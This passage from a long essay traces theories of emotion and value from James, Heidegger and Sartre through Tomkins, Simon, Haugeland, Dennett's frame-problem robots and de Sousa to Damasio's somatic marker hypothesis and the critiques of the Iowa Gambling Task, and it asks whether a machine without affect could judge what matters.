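The thought experiment shows at most how the world would seem to a spectator who felt nothing, not that values themselves would vanish. If I lost all emotion, the man in the next bed would still be in pain, and the pain would still be bad for him. If he and everyone else lost all affect too, perhaps nothing would matter, because nothing could go well or badly for anybody. But that would make affect part of what is valuable, which is different from being our means of discovering it. Moore would have rejected even this conclusion, since he held that truths about what is good in itself do not depend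 on what exists.

James had real cases to draw on when considering whether we would lose our access to values if we lost our emotions. The French priest Gratry described a breakdown in his student days when he could still have talked about happiness and love but no longer understood anything about them or believed that they existed, which sounds like a loss of access. But a woman whose letter James had quoted in 1884 could see that her children were growing up handsome and healthy, and knew that she ought to be delighted, although she felt no delight. Neither of them lacked affect altogether, because both were suffering badly, and both had felt ordinary emotions for years before. We can therefore learn little from their reports about what a being that had never felt anything could know.

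The cases support a loss of motivation more clearly. James cites a magistrate with liver disease who said the thought of his home, his wife and his absent children moved him as little as a theorem of Euclid. He still went to the theatre, but only out of habit. Nothing in the account suggests he had stopped believing his children mattered. James's main example, the novelist Leo Tolstoy, is less clear. At about 50, with a loving family and growing fame, Tolstoy lost his appetite for life and also became convinced that it was meaningless. He thought he had sobered up and seen the truth, but one could equally say he had mistaken his own condition for a fact about the world.

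### Moods that reveal and emotions that falsify

James assumed that we start with bare facts and that emotion adds their importance. Martin Heidegger reversed this order in section 29 of *Being and Time* (1927). He argued that we are always in some mood, even if it is only the flat mood of an ordinary afternoon, and that this mood already makes our situation one in which things can matter to us. A person walking home at night hears each footstep as threatening or reassuring from the start. She does not first hear a neutral sound, then judge it dangerous and then become afraid. The bare facts come later, when she looks at things with detachment, and Heidegger thought that even this detachment required a calm mood.

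Heidegger claimed that pure looking, however deep, could never discover that something was threatening, because a threat exists only for someone who can be harmed and to whom the harm matters. That is plausible for the person under threat, but other people can recognise dangers that do not affect them. A vet could presumably learn from a table of poisons which plants threaten sheep. Heidegger might answer that she learns from the table only what the plants do to sheep, and that she sees a threat because she cares about sheep or has taken on a job that requires her to care. The disagreement is then about whether knowing that a plant will kill the sheep already counts as knowing that they are in danger.

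Heidegger accepted that moods can mislead us. A bad mood, he says, blinds us to ourselves and veils our surroundings.

Sartre made the case against emotion in his *Sketch for a Theory of the Emotions* (1939). He described emotion as a way of changing the world by magic when we cannot change it by ordinary means. Someone who reaches for grapes and cannot get them decides that they are too sour, and comes to experience them that way. A man facing a wild animal faints, which does nothing to the animal but removes it from his consciousness. Someone who has lost his money ought to look for new ways of managing, such as taking the bus instead of driving. If he sinks into sadness instead, the world turns grey and uniform, and nothing in it seems to require any effort. Sartre's account offers a rival explanation of the flat world that James took from his melancholy patients, because it implies that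 the sad man's emotion makes things look flat, and so he has not found out how they look without emotion.

Sartre's examples are persuasive, but most involve people who cannot cope. It is hard to see what a nurse escapes by worrying about a patient she could have left alone. Poellner points out that Sartre did not think all emotions distort. The *Sketch* recognises another main type, in which the object supplies the emotion's meaning, and Sartre later wrote that his indignation had presented an act to him as base. He never worked out this side of his theory in detail.

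He did insist that people believe in what they feel while they are feeling it. This is a problem for Brentano, who relied on our ability to experience a feeling as correct. A man who is angry at a colleague's remark may have noticed that it was cruel, or he may be angry because he could not think of a reply. Either way, the remark will seem cruel to him while the anger lasts.

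## Affect as amplifier, and the first arguments about machines (1962–1995)

The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins built a theory of affect on its power to make things urgent. Anger, for example, can make a remark seem cruel and also keep it in mind, so that an hour later the person is still composing replies. According to Frank and Wilson (2020), in *A Silvan Tomkins Handbook*, Tomkins first presented the theory at Yale in the early 1950s, in a paper titled "Drive Theory Is Dead". Behaviourists and psychoanalysts both explained what people do by drives, or bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and sex. Every psychology journal in the United States rejected the paper, and it came out in French in 1956. Tomkins then expanded the theory in *Affect Imagery Consciousness*, the first volume of which appeared in 1962.

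### Why suffocation feels urgent

Tomkins argued that the need for air gets most of its urgency from panic, which amplifies a drive signal that is not very strong by itself. A man whose windpipe is blocked claws at his throat and can think of nothing else. Tomkins pointed to pilots in the Second World War who lost oxygen gradually at 35,000 feet, refused to put on their masks, and in some cases died smiling. They needed air as badly as the choking man, but they felt euphoric instead of panicking.

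This is weaker evidence than Tomkins supposed. The sensation of suffocating comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and a pilot in thin air can still breathe carbon dioxide out. The pilots may therefore have had little signal for panic to amplify. Lack of oxygen also impairs the brain directly, so their bad decisions may not have come from missing affect. Still, the case shows that a person can be close to death without anything seeming urgent to them.

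Tomkins thought that hunger works the same way. A newborn's distress makes its hunger harder to bear, and the two together make it cry. Affect can also weaken a drive, as when disgust or fear takes away someone's appetite.

Drives are a fairly exact guide to action. Hunger, for example, is felt in the stomach, and food relieves it. Tomkins imagined rewiring the body so that a person felt hunger in the urethra and sexual desire in the palm of the hand. Such a person would look for relief in the wrong places and would neither survive nor reproduce. Affects are a less precise guide. Fear can last for a moment or a lifetime, it has no fixed place in the body, and no single act reliably ends it. People can also fear anything. Tomkins therefore claimed of the affect system that "without its amplification, nothing else matters—and with its amplification, anything else can matter".

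In a text published by the Tomkins Institute, Tomkins compares a person born without affects to someone born colour-blind. Such a person would be indifferent, unlike James's melancholic patients. He would not be depressed or in despair, because those states are themselves full of meaning. But Tomkins was imagining this person and had no case to examine.

Something can matter to a person because he cares about it or because it affects his welfare. A man may be terrified of pigeons and unconcerned about his rising blood pressure, even though the blood pressure matters more to his health. Tomkins explains how people come to care about things. He saw affect as an amplifier, which makes a speech louder whether or not the speech is true, and he did not claim that affect picks out the things that deserve attention. He thought that, before any learning, affects respond to the pattern of activity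 in the nerves. A very steep rise produces startle, a slower one fear and a still slower one interest, while activity that stays too high produces distress or anger. A gunshot and a bursting paper bag could therefore startle a baby equally, and it takes perception, memory and thought to tell them apart.

### Affect before meaning

In 1995 the literary scholars Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick and Adam Frank introduced Tomkins to readers in the humanities with *Shame and Its Sisters*, a selection of his writings. They valued his claim that affects can attach to any object, which let critics discuss what people care about without tracing it all back to sex. Their main example was shame, which Tomkins held we feel when something interrupts our interest or enjoyment without ending it. A boy who waves to a friend, then realizes it is a stranger, is ashamed partly because he still wants somebody to wave back.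 His shame reveals an attachment, but not whether the attachment is a good one.

The philosopher Brian Massumi went further in *The Autonomy of Affect*, also published in 1995. He used "affect" for a bodily intensity that comes before meaning, and "emotion" for what remains once we have named that intensity and fitted it into a story. He discusses a study in which children rated scenes from a short film about a melting snowman and found the saddest ones the most pleasant. Massumi concluded that intensity follows a different logic from the story's content. A simpler explanation is that the children enjoyed the sad scenes as adults enjoy tragedies, which they could hardly do without following the plot.

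In *The Cultural Politics of Emotion* (2004), Sara Ahmed asked how emotions come to attach to particular people. She analysed British political speeches in which words like "flood" and "swamped" appeared alongside "asylum seekers". After enough repetition, a listener may feel afraid of a man he has never met and experience the man himself as frightening, though much of the fear comes from what the listener has heard. By 2021 affect theory was familiar enough to feature in a television comedy about an English department. In a scene recounted by Frank (2024) in *Tomkins in Tension*, a professor tells a would-be lecturer that his dissertation is stuck in the 1980s, and puts affect theory at the top of her list of what has happened since.

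In *The Turn to Affect* (2011), the historian Ruth Leys objected to separating affect from meaning. She argued that a bodily response that comes before any grasp of its object is not about that object and cannot be mistaken about it. Two people whose bodies respond differently to a speech would then differ only as they might in height, without disagreeing. On such a theory, affect could influence people but could not evaluate anything.

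I find no good reply to this for Massumi, and Tomkins can answer only part of it. He can say that affect always works together with perception, memory and thought, and that the combination is about something even if affect alone is not. But he then gives up the idea that affect by itself tells us what is valuable.

### Preferences and inferences

By then, psychologists were having a similar dispute, using experimental evidence. In *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980), Robert Zajonc argued that we can like or dislike a thing before we recognise it, let alone reason about it. He and William Kunst-Wilson had flashed irregular octagons at people, showing each shape five times for a thousandth of a second. When they then presented each old shape beside a new one, people identified the old shape 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but said they liked it better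 60 per cent of the time.

Richard Lazarus replied that emotion always depends on *appraisal*, meaning an assessment of what a situation implies for one's well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Magda Arnold introduced the notion into psychology in 1960, and Lazarus later claimed that appraisal is necessary and sufficient for emotion. In his experiments of the 1960s, people watched a film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. Viewers showed fewer bodily signs of stress when the commentary denied the pain or described the rite with an anthropologist's detachment. Because the pictures were the same, the difference must have come from how viewers interpreted them.

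Zajonc and Lazarus were partly arguing about words. Lazarus could deny that a slight preference for an octagon is an emotion. He also allowed appraisals to be instant and unconscious, and Zajonc's participants must have processed the octagons somehow to prefer them, so Lazarus could call that processing an appraisal. This made his position hard to refute, because he could suppose a hidden appraisal whenever an emotion seemed to arrive without one.

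Suppose a system only draws inferences, without liking or disliking anything. If Lazarus is right, the evaluating happens in the appraisal, which the system might be able to do if it had a standard to assess events against. For Lazarus that standard is the person's own goals and well-being, but a hospital program could use the patient's. If Zajonc is right, people have a way of evaluating things that the system lacks. The octagon experiment gives no reason to think that this way is accurate, though, since the old shapes were no better than the new ones and people preferred them only because they had seen them before. A quick dislike can be useful, as when a bitter taste warns of poison, but a chemical test may detect the poison too.

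### Neisser's complaint and Simon's interrupt

By the early 1960s computers could prove theorems and play passable chess. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes how people responded by treating emotions and feelings, rather than intelligence, as the essence of being human. Some philosophers now denied that machines have minds because they lack the emotions that animals share with us, although philosophers had once denied that animals have minds because they cannot do arithmetic.

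In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *Science* that human thinking differs from any existing or planned program in three ways. It is part of a process of growth, it begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that association, and, like almost everything people do, it serves several motives at once. A man playing chess with his daughter may want her to enjoy the game and to be in bed by eight, as well as wanting to win, while a chess program was designed only to win.

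Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of these programs, thought Neisser had described them correctly. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) set out to show how an information-processing system could have mixed motives and emotions, and left growth for another paper. He was trying to explain people, and said the capabilities of computers were not his subject.

Simon assumed that the mind does only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. To reach a certain block, for example, a person runs one routine for walking a block and another for crossing the street, repeating both until they arrive. A routine can end because it has reached its goal, come close enough, run out of time, or tried a set of methods that failed. Simon calls the last two impatience and discouragement, though neither needs to involve any feeling.

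Mixed motives are fairly easy to add to a system and require nothing resembling emotion. The system can queue its goals and meet several standards with one action. In Simon's example, a gentleman in a dinner jacket satisfies his hunger by eating cooked, legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork.

Queues fail, however, when a need cannot wait. A pedestrian who finishes his current routine before reacting to an oncoming car could be killed. Simon therefore adds an *interrupt*, a process that monitors almost continuously for urgent conditions while the main work goes on, and that can set that work aside. The trigger may be a sudden noise, a bodily need that has passed its threshold, or a memory that arouses anxiety. The interruption replaces the current goals with new ones. In people it also speeds the heart and produces feelings, but Simon deliberately leaves these effects out of the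 theory and identifies emotion with the interruption mechanism.

The theory accounts for some familiar facts. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off her conversation to look at the road, while a practised cyclist can talk and steer at the same time and is alarmed less often. A trained soldier who hears aircraft begins a long series of useful actions. If an alarm persists, it keeps interrupting even the person's response to it, until the person can no longer cope.

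But if emotion is only an interrupt, then even very simple programs can have emotions. Simon mentions EPAM, a program that simulated people memorising nonsense syllables. When the drum that displayed the syllables turned, EPAM interrupted its learning to attend to the new syllable. Hardly anyone would say that it had an emotion. Simon admits in a footnote that the theory probably does not cover being moved by music, where nothing urgent has happened.

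Simon also says much less about which things *ought* to interrupt. His basic cases are sudden and intense, but the nurse's pale patient is quiet, while the woman in bed six is loud. An interrupt that responded to loudness would send the nurse to the wrong bed. Simon does allow that, through learning, new signs can come to interrupt and old ones can stop doing so. The nurse may well have learned to worry about silence this way. If so, much of her skill lies in that learning, and the interrupt only puts it to use.

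### Emotions that nobody installs

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended Simon's idea from single alarms to a whole mind. Their robot would have many motives, along with beliefs, perceptions and processes that generate new motives. Satisfying or frustrating a motive, or merely imagining doing so, could disturb other processes. They thought emotions consist of such disturbances, so engineers would not need to add them separately. In an online discussion, Sloman (1990) agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world.

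Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird (1987) tried to match each emotion to a kind of disturbance. In their theory, emotions arise when goals conflict or something interrupts them. Sadness goes with the failure of a major plan, anger with an obstacle to one, and fear with a threat to the goal of staying alive. Each emotion puts the whole system into a suitable state without first sending every part a full report of what has gone wrong, which would take longer.

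A system with alarms still needs a way to decide which ones get through. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) give each new motive a degree of *insistence*, a quick estimate of how important and urgent it is. A filter keeps motives that are not insistent enough from interrupting the system's thinking. They planned to test the design on a robot nursemaid looking after a nursery of robot babies, which run down their batteries and fall into ditches. The nursemaid cannot calculate the exact importance of every baby's situation before deciding whether to think about it, because the calculation would use up the attention the filter is meant to protect.

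Quick estimates are often wrong, so a motive can be insistent without being important. Such a motive keeps getting through the filter even after the system has decided to ignore it. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska later used this idea in *Mental Perturbance* to study worry, rumination and obsession, in which people lose control of their attention. A machine built this way might therefore have this fault of emotion as well as its uses.

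*Analysis of a model of emotions* reports that by the 1990s many theorists held that any machine with needs, limited knowledge and limited power would have to be emotional to survive. The argument depends on the machine having needs of its own. A paper warning chart has none and can lie in a drawer for years without harm. A program that monitors forty patients faces competing demands and limited time, but the demands are the patients'. It needs some way to interrupt itself to respond to them, but it is harder to see why anything must be at stake for the program itself.

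### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that something did have to be at stake. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he argued that programs were failing to understand ordinary English because computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on the essay, goes through his reasons, some of which concern common sense. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet", a reader has to know why people hang wet raincoats over bathtubs to work out that "it" is the coat. Haugeland thought other passages require more than knowledge.

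One of Haugeland's examples is about a friend who kept a white rat. A dog on campus frightened the rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. A translator into German has to choose between words that make "sheepish" mean simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland says that only someone who appreciates how embarrassing the incident was can choose correctly. Embarrassment makes sense only to a being whose sense of itself matters to it and can be damaged by events.

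This has not held up as a prediction about translation. Present-day language models can translate such anecdotes and explain why people laugh at them. The failure matters more for Haugeland than for some other critics. In Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he contrasts himself with the philosopher John Searle, who argued that language programs would understand nothing even if they worked beautifully. Haugeland says he started from the fact that they did not work and tried to explain why. Some programs now work, so his explanation needs another defence.

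*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) had already identified two gaps in a later version of the argument. First, Haugeland had not shown that one must simulate a person's involvement with himself to understand it. Doctors seem to do something like understanding without simulating when they learn to recognise signs of a pain they have never had, though they have had other pains to go by. Second, even if simulation is necessary, a system might simulate the involvement without having it.

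Haugeland's defenders now put less weight on what programs can do. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his essay to language models and argues that understanding requires both caring and the capacity to take responsibility. If so, a perfect translation of the rat story doesn't prove understanding, because the translator might produce the right words without it. No performance can then refute the claim, but failures of performance can no longer support it either. Responsibility does fit the nurse's case, since she has to answer for her phone call, whereas a translation program does not answer for its German.

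*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues, following Heidegger, that AI systems without care cannot question whether optimising is appropriate or challenge their own goals. That would be a serious defect in a judge of value. A hospital program designed only to keep patients alive, for instance, could never check whether a dying man wanted to survive. But a designer could include the man's wishes among the program's goals, and people often fail to question their own goals because they care about them so much.

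### The robot and the bomb

Caring might also help with the more basic difficulty of knowing what to think about. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the *frame problem* in 1969. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic, and found that for every action they had to state all the things it leaves unchanged. If a robot paints a box, they had to state that the box does not move, that the door stays shut, and so on without end. Logicians have since found adequate ways around this. Philosophers adopted the name for the broader question of how any thinking system finds what is relevant without first going through everything that is not.

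The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but never inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery.

The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started another useless proof, when the bomb explodes. They program a third robot to separate relevant from irrelevant effects. The bomb explodes again while this robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant effects to a list of things to ignore.

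The third robot fails because checking whether something is irrelevant requires thinking about it. A person would see the bomb beside the battery and never consider the walls.

### De Sousa's answer

According to Seager's summary, Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotion is nature's solution to the frame problem, because it quickly and effortlessly focuses our attention on the relevant features of our surroundings. While an emotion lasts, it limits the facts we take into account, the conclusions we draw from them and the options we consider. A person frightened by a bomb thinks about the bomb, the door and her legs. On de Sousa's account, she still uses reason to reach a conclusion, but fear leaves her few enough things to consider that she can get through them all.

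He thought we learn emotions from typical situations, which he called paradigm scenarios. A child meets anger, loss or danger first in family life and later in stories, and learns what to notice in each and how people respond. When a new situation resembles one of these, we feel the same emotion and notice the same kinds of things. This mechanism can also ruin people, as it does in Othello. Iago makes Othello jealous by drawing his attention to a handkerchief and a few glances, without having to prove that Desdemona is unfaithful, and Othello then finds the rest of the evidence himself.

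Critics have asked whether the emotion comes too late to help. To be afraid of the bomb, I must already have picked it out from the furniture as the thing to fear, so something other than fear has solved at least part of the problem. De Sousa can reply that a rough resemblance to past dangers is enough to start the fear, much as Descartes's man ran from a shape related to old injuries. This reply is plausible for bombs and animals, but less so for a patient who might be bleeding or might only have quarrelled with his son, where the difficulty is telling which kind of situation it is. Habits, skills and cues in the surroundings also narrow what we consider. A driver changing gear ignores almost everything about the gearbox without feeling anything about it.

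Another worry is that emotion may shut out too much of what a person knows. Some philosophers explain emotion's speed by supposing that it works as a module, a mental system closed off from most of a person's knowledge. Karen Jones argued in 2006 that this should make us pessimistic about how much emotion can help practical reasoning. If my fear is closed off from what I know, it will persist even after I learn that the bomb is a fake. Majeed replies that emotional systems can keep important features of modules and still let in enough knowledge to be useful. Whether emotion makes people more or less rational is an empirical question, and *Foundations of Emotion*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, still describes it as debated.

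### Would a priority device do?

Suppose the designers give a fourth robot a simple device that puts anything explosive near the battery at the top of a list before reasoning starts. The robot considers only the first five items, and after ten seconds it acts on the best plan so far. It would probably save the battery, though it feels no fear. Chess programs had similarly been ignoring most of the possible moves since the 1950s. De Sousa's argument shows that reasoning needs limits it does not set for itself, but not that those limits must be felt.

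His defender can object that the device works only because its designers knew about the bomb. In a kitchen with a gas leak, the robot's list would be useless. Human fear can attach to gas, a tone of voice or a line in a contract, which is the generality that Tomkins found in affect. This is a good objection to a fixed list, but it does not show that a device without feeling could not generalize and learn. Language models already pick out much of what is relevant in everyday situations that nobody listed for them. They learned this from human writing, so human emotion may have shaped what they select, even if the models have none.

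Like the imaginary ward robot, a device with enough of these abilities might have a functional emotion, and it would then not be affect-free. The argument from the frame problem is therefore stronger against a system with nothing like affect than against one that merely lacks feeling.

It leaves open whether the state must also be good or bad for the robot itself. Dennett's robot has its own reason to rescue the battery, because it has to fend for itself. Designers later tried to give real machines something similar. Dennett's *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, for example, describes the self-protective activities planned for the humanoid robot Cog. If a robot rescued somebody else's battery instead, its priorities would come from the owner's needs, through whoever programmed or trained it.

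Seager's own version of de Sousa's view offers some support for this possibility. He holds that emotions project value onto the world, so the danger we seem to see in a cliff is not strictly there. But the danger we project depends on the fact that creatures like us can fall off the cliff. Without projecting anything, a machine could work out that a sheep might fall, though it would have to be told, or have learned, that falling is bad for sheep.

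A device that ranked patients by pallor and silence would treat the bleeding man and the dying man alike, and the nurse may feel the same alarm at both beds. She does better than the device only if her knowledge of the dying man's wishes can change what she attends to. If that knowledge could not affect her emotion, she would keep reaching for the emergency bell.

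## Damasio's patients and the gambling task (1994–2019)

De Sousa had argued that emotion gives reasoning limits it cannot set for itself, but he had no example of a person who reasoned without those limits. Antonio Damasio, then at the University of Iowa, thought he had several. In *Descartes' Error*, he described people who kept their intelligence after brain damage but lost much of their emotion, and who then repeatedly made ruinous decisions.

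### Elliot

Damasio's main example was a man he called Elliot. Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job at a business firm, when a tumour began to press on his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged, including much of the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes) on both sides.

Afterwards Elliot could still do each part of his job, but nobody could trust him to keep to a schedule. When he had to sort a client's papers, he might spend the whole afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date or by size. His employer dismissed him. He went into business with a disreputable partner, against his friends' advice, and lost his savings. His first marriage ended, and then his second.

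Yet he did well on nearly every test. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) lists working memory, attention, mental flexibility and even social knowledge among the abilities he kept. When a researcher asked him how to handle awkward social situations, he suggested many sensible options, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot's story upset him more than it upset Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that such things had once moved him and no longer did. Other patients with similar damage also reacted abnormally to emotional pictures, both in the feelings they reported and in their bodily responses. Damasio concluded that these patients made bad decisions because they had lost their emotional reactions.

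This is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong. A stroke can take away both a person's speech and the use of his right hand, though neither ability depends on the other. Elliot's emotions and good sense might likewise have depended on neighbouring tissue but not on each other. Damasio also cited Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who became unreliable after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848, but the historian Malcolm Macmillan has disputed Damasio's account.

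### How a somatic marker works

Damasio called his explanation the *somatic marker hypothesis*, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a man once lost money to a charming business partner and is now considering another one. On Damasio's account, four things happen:

1. When he lost the money, his heart raced and his stomach tightened. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of deal and that state of his body.
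2. When he imagines signing the new deal, the same region brings back some of the bodily state.
3. Other parts of his brain register the change. He may experience it as a bad gut feeling, or it may influence him without his noticing.
4. The signal marks the deal as bad before he has worked out its costs and benefits. He can drop it at once and save his reasoning for the options that are left.

A promising option can get a positive marker in the same way. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes a passage in which Damasio compared a negative marker to an "alarm bell" and a positive one to a "beacon of incentive".

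The brain can also bypass the body. In what Damasio calls the "as-if" loop, it represents the expected tightening of the stomach, though the stomach doesn't change, and uses that representation as the marker. This is faster than waiting for the body to react.

Damasio thus gave the bodily changes in James's theory a further role in decision-making, which amounts to a biological version of de Sousa's answer to the frame problem. Elliot sorting his papers is a little like Dennett's third robot, which was still listing things to ignore when the bomb went off. Damasio thought that markers assist reasoning and can be wrong. His hypothesis is a causal claim about how human beings decide, along with a modest claim that markers usually improve their decisions.

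### Four decks of cards

Ordinary tests had not detected Elliot's problem, so in 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a card game meant to detect it, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player isn't told in advance.

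| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of those ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five losses of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one loss of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A win 10 × $100 = $1,000, but the five losses total $1,250, so the player ends up $250 down. Ten cards from deck C win only 10 × $50 = $500, but the losses total 5 × $50 = $250, so the player ends up $250 ahead. On average, each card from A or B loses $25 and each card from C or D earns $25.

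The bad decks look better at first, so a player has to give up an early favourite to do well. The first eight cards of deck B each pay $100 with no losses, but the ninth brings a loss of $1,250.

The 1994 experiment compared 44 healthy people with six patients whose brain damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never improved.

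In later experiments the researchers also measured *skin conductance*, which rises when people are aroused because they sweat slightly more. Both groups reacted after winning or losing. After some experience of the game, healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before taking a card, and more strongly when the card was from a bad deck. The patients did not show this anticipatory response, which Bechara and Damasio took to be a somatic marker.

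In the best-known version, published in 1997, Damasio and his colleagues tested ten healthy people and six patients, stopping the game every so often to ask what players knew and felt about it. The healthy players began to have a hunch about the decks around the 50th card, and those who could explain the game did so around the 80th. According to the researchers, the healthy players were already favouring the good decks, and reacting before they drew from the bad ones, when they still had no idea what was going on. Three of them never worked the game out but played well anyway. Three of the six patients kept choosing badly even after working it out.

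The nurse's job included ranking what she had noticed and then acting on it. Those three patients ranked the decks correctly but did not act on their ranking. If their loss of emotion explains this, it took away some of their motivation but left their judgement of the decks intact. That fits Brassfield's reading of Descartes better than it fits Brentano or Scheler, who thought that feeling lets us know what is good, but the evidence comes from only three people.

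### Did the players already know?

Maia and McClelland, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said, because someone with a tentative idea about deck B may not mention it in answer to a vague question. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated what it would pay, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. Another 20 students answered the original open questions and played about as well, so answering the questionnaire probably hadn't helped the first group learn the game.

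From the first round of questions onwards, most students could identify a deck that was a good choice given the cards they had seen so far. When they chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify the choice. They knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that in the 1997 experiment, the evidence that participants chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

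They acknowledged that being able to report knowledge when asked does not prove that the knowledge guided the choice. But if players have that knowledge by the time they start to play well, we can explain their play without a hidden bodily signal.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had never required players to be ignorant of how the game worked. It held that emotional signals help people decide, and a person can have both the signal and the knowledge. They also asked why the patients who understood the game kept losing if knowledge was enough. Dunn and colleagues saw the first part of this reply as a retreat, because the Iowa researchers had earlier stressed that unconscious signals guide people before they know anything about the game.

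The 1997 study's claim about timing has not held up well. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, asked players about the decks after every ten cards while recording their skin conductance. Players learned to choose well once they had the relevant knowledge, without sweating more before one kind of deck than the other.

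### What the sweat and the body contribute

It is also unclear what the sweating means, because the decks that are bad in the long run, A and B, also involve larger sums. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players now sweated more before taking cards from the good decks, and they still chose them more often. This suggests that skin conductance reflects how much a player could win or lose on the next card.

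Damasio's group answered that the sweat could reflect a positive marker in the new game and a negative one in the old. That's possible, but a player would then need some other signal to tell the two apart. A response that is the same for good and bad outcomes could make him pay attention without helping him choose. Skin conductance measures arousal but gives little information about valence.

Other researchers tested whether the body is involved at all. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing responses such as sweating, played better than healthy people. Patients with spinal injuries at the neck, which block many signals from the body, played about as well as healthy people. Defenders can say that signals from hormones or facial muscles still reached these patients' brains, or that the as-if loop took over. Dunn and colleagues object that nobody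 could test a person in whom all these routes were blocked, so the hypothesis is very hard to refute.

The idea of a bodily detour still has critics. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats it as a weakened revival of James's theory and argues against both. But this dispute is about how emotion influences decisions. If emotion acts mainly through the as-if loop, it may still guide decisions while the body contributes little, and a machine could have the equivalent of a marker without a body.

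### Shuffling the cards

In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) proposed an explanation for the patients' poor play that does not rely on missing markers. They thought the patients had trouble with *reversal learning*, which means changing a response when it is no longer rewarded. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, patients with damage in this part of the brain could report that the rule had changed but went on responding as before.

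Fellows and Farah tested the idea by reordering the cards within each deck. The totals did not change, but the $100 decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with ventromedial damage now did about as well as healthy players. They could apparently learn that a deck was bad if early wins had not first led them to prefer it.

This is a serious problem for the original account, because if the patients could not mark the bad decks, they should have failed with the shuffled cards as well. The same researchers found that people with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes also play the original game badly, apparently for different reasons, so a bad score doesn't show that a player lacks emotion. Dunn and colleagues describe one patient with frontal damage who played badly although his emotional reactions seemed largely normal.

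Bechara and colleagues answered that giving up a favourite deck requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland (2005) saw no need to assume this signal was a somatic marker. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deep brain region that helps to select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The signal could therefore travel from the cortex to the striatum without involving the body.

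The critics' explanation still involves affect in the broad sense. The signal that should turn the player away from a losing deck is a response to how good or bad the results are for him. If it does turn him away, it does much of what affect does, even if he never sweats or feels afraid. So the results with the reordered cards count strongly against somatic markers as Damasio described them, but much less against the idea that human choice relies on some kind of affect.

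### Decks that usually win

All of this assumes that healthy players learn to prefer the decks that pay in the long run. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, suspected that players mostly prefer decks that win often. The original game cannot easily separate the two preferences. When a card from deck C wins $50 and loses $50, the player breaks even, so C rarely produces a net loss, whereas deck A produces one on half of its first ten cards.

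They therefore changed the amounts. In their version, decks A and C both lost on five cards out of ten, while B and D lost on one, and the overall results stayed at −$250 for A and B and +$250 for C and D. Forty-eight students played the game twice, 200 cards in all. They preferred B and D, the decks that usually win, and the long-run result made no significant difference to their choices. When the researchers asked them to plan another 200 cards, they still favoured B and D.

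The data from Carnegie Mellon show the same preference for deck B. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted each deck separately and found that the students who answered the detailed questionnaire took about 22 cards from deck B and 15 from deck A, while those who answered the original questions took 27 and 14. Both groups took more than half their cards from the good decks overall, so they had learned something, but not to avoid deck B. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which people chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies.

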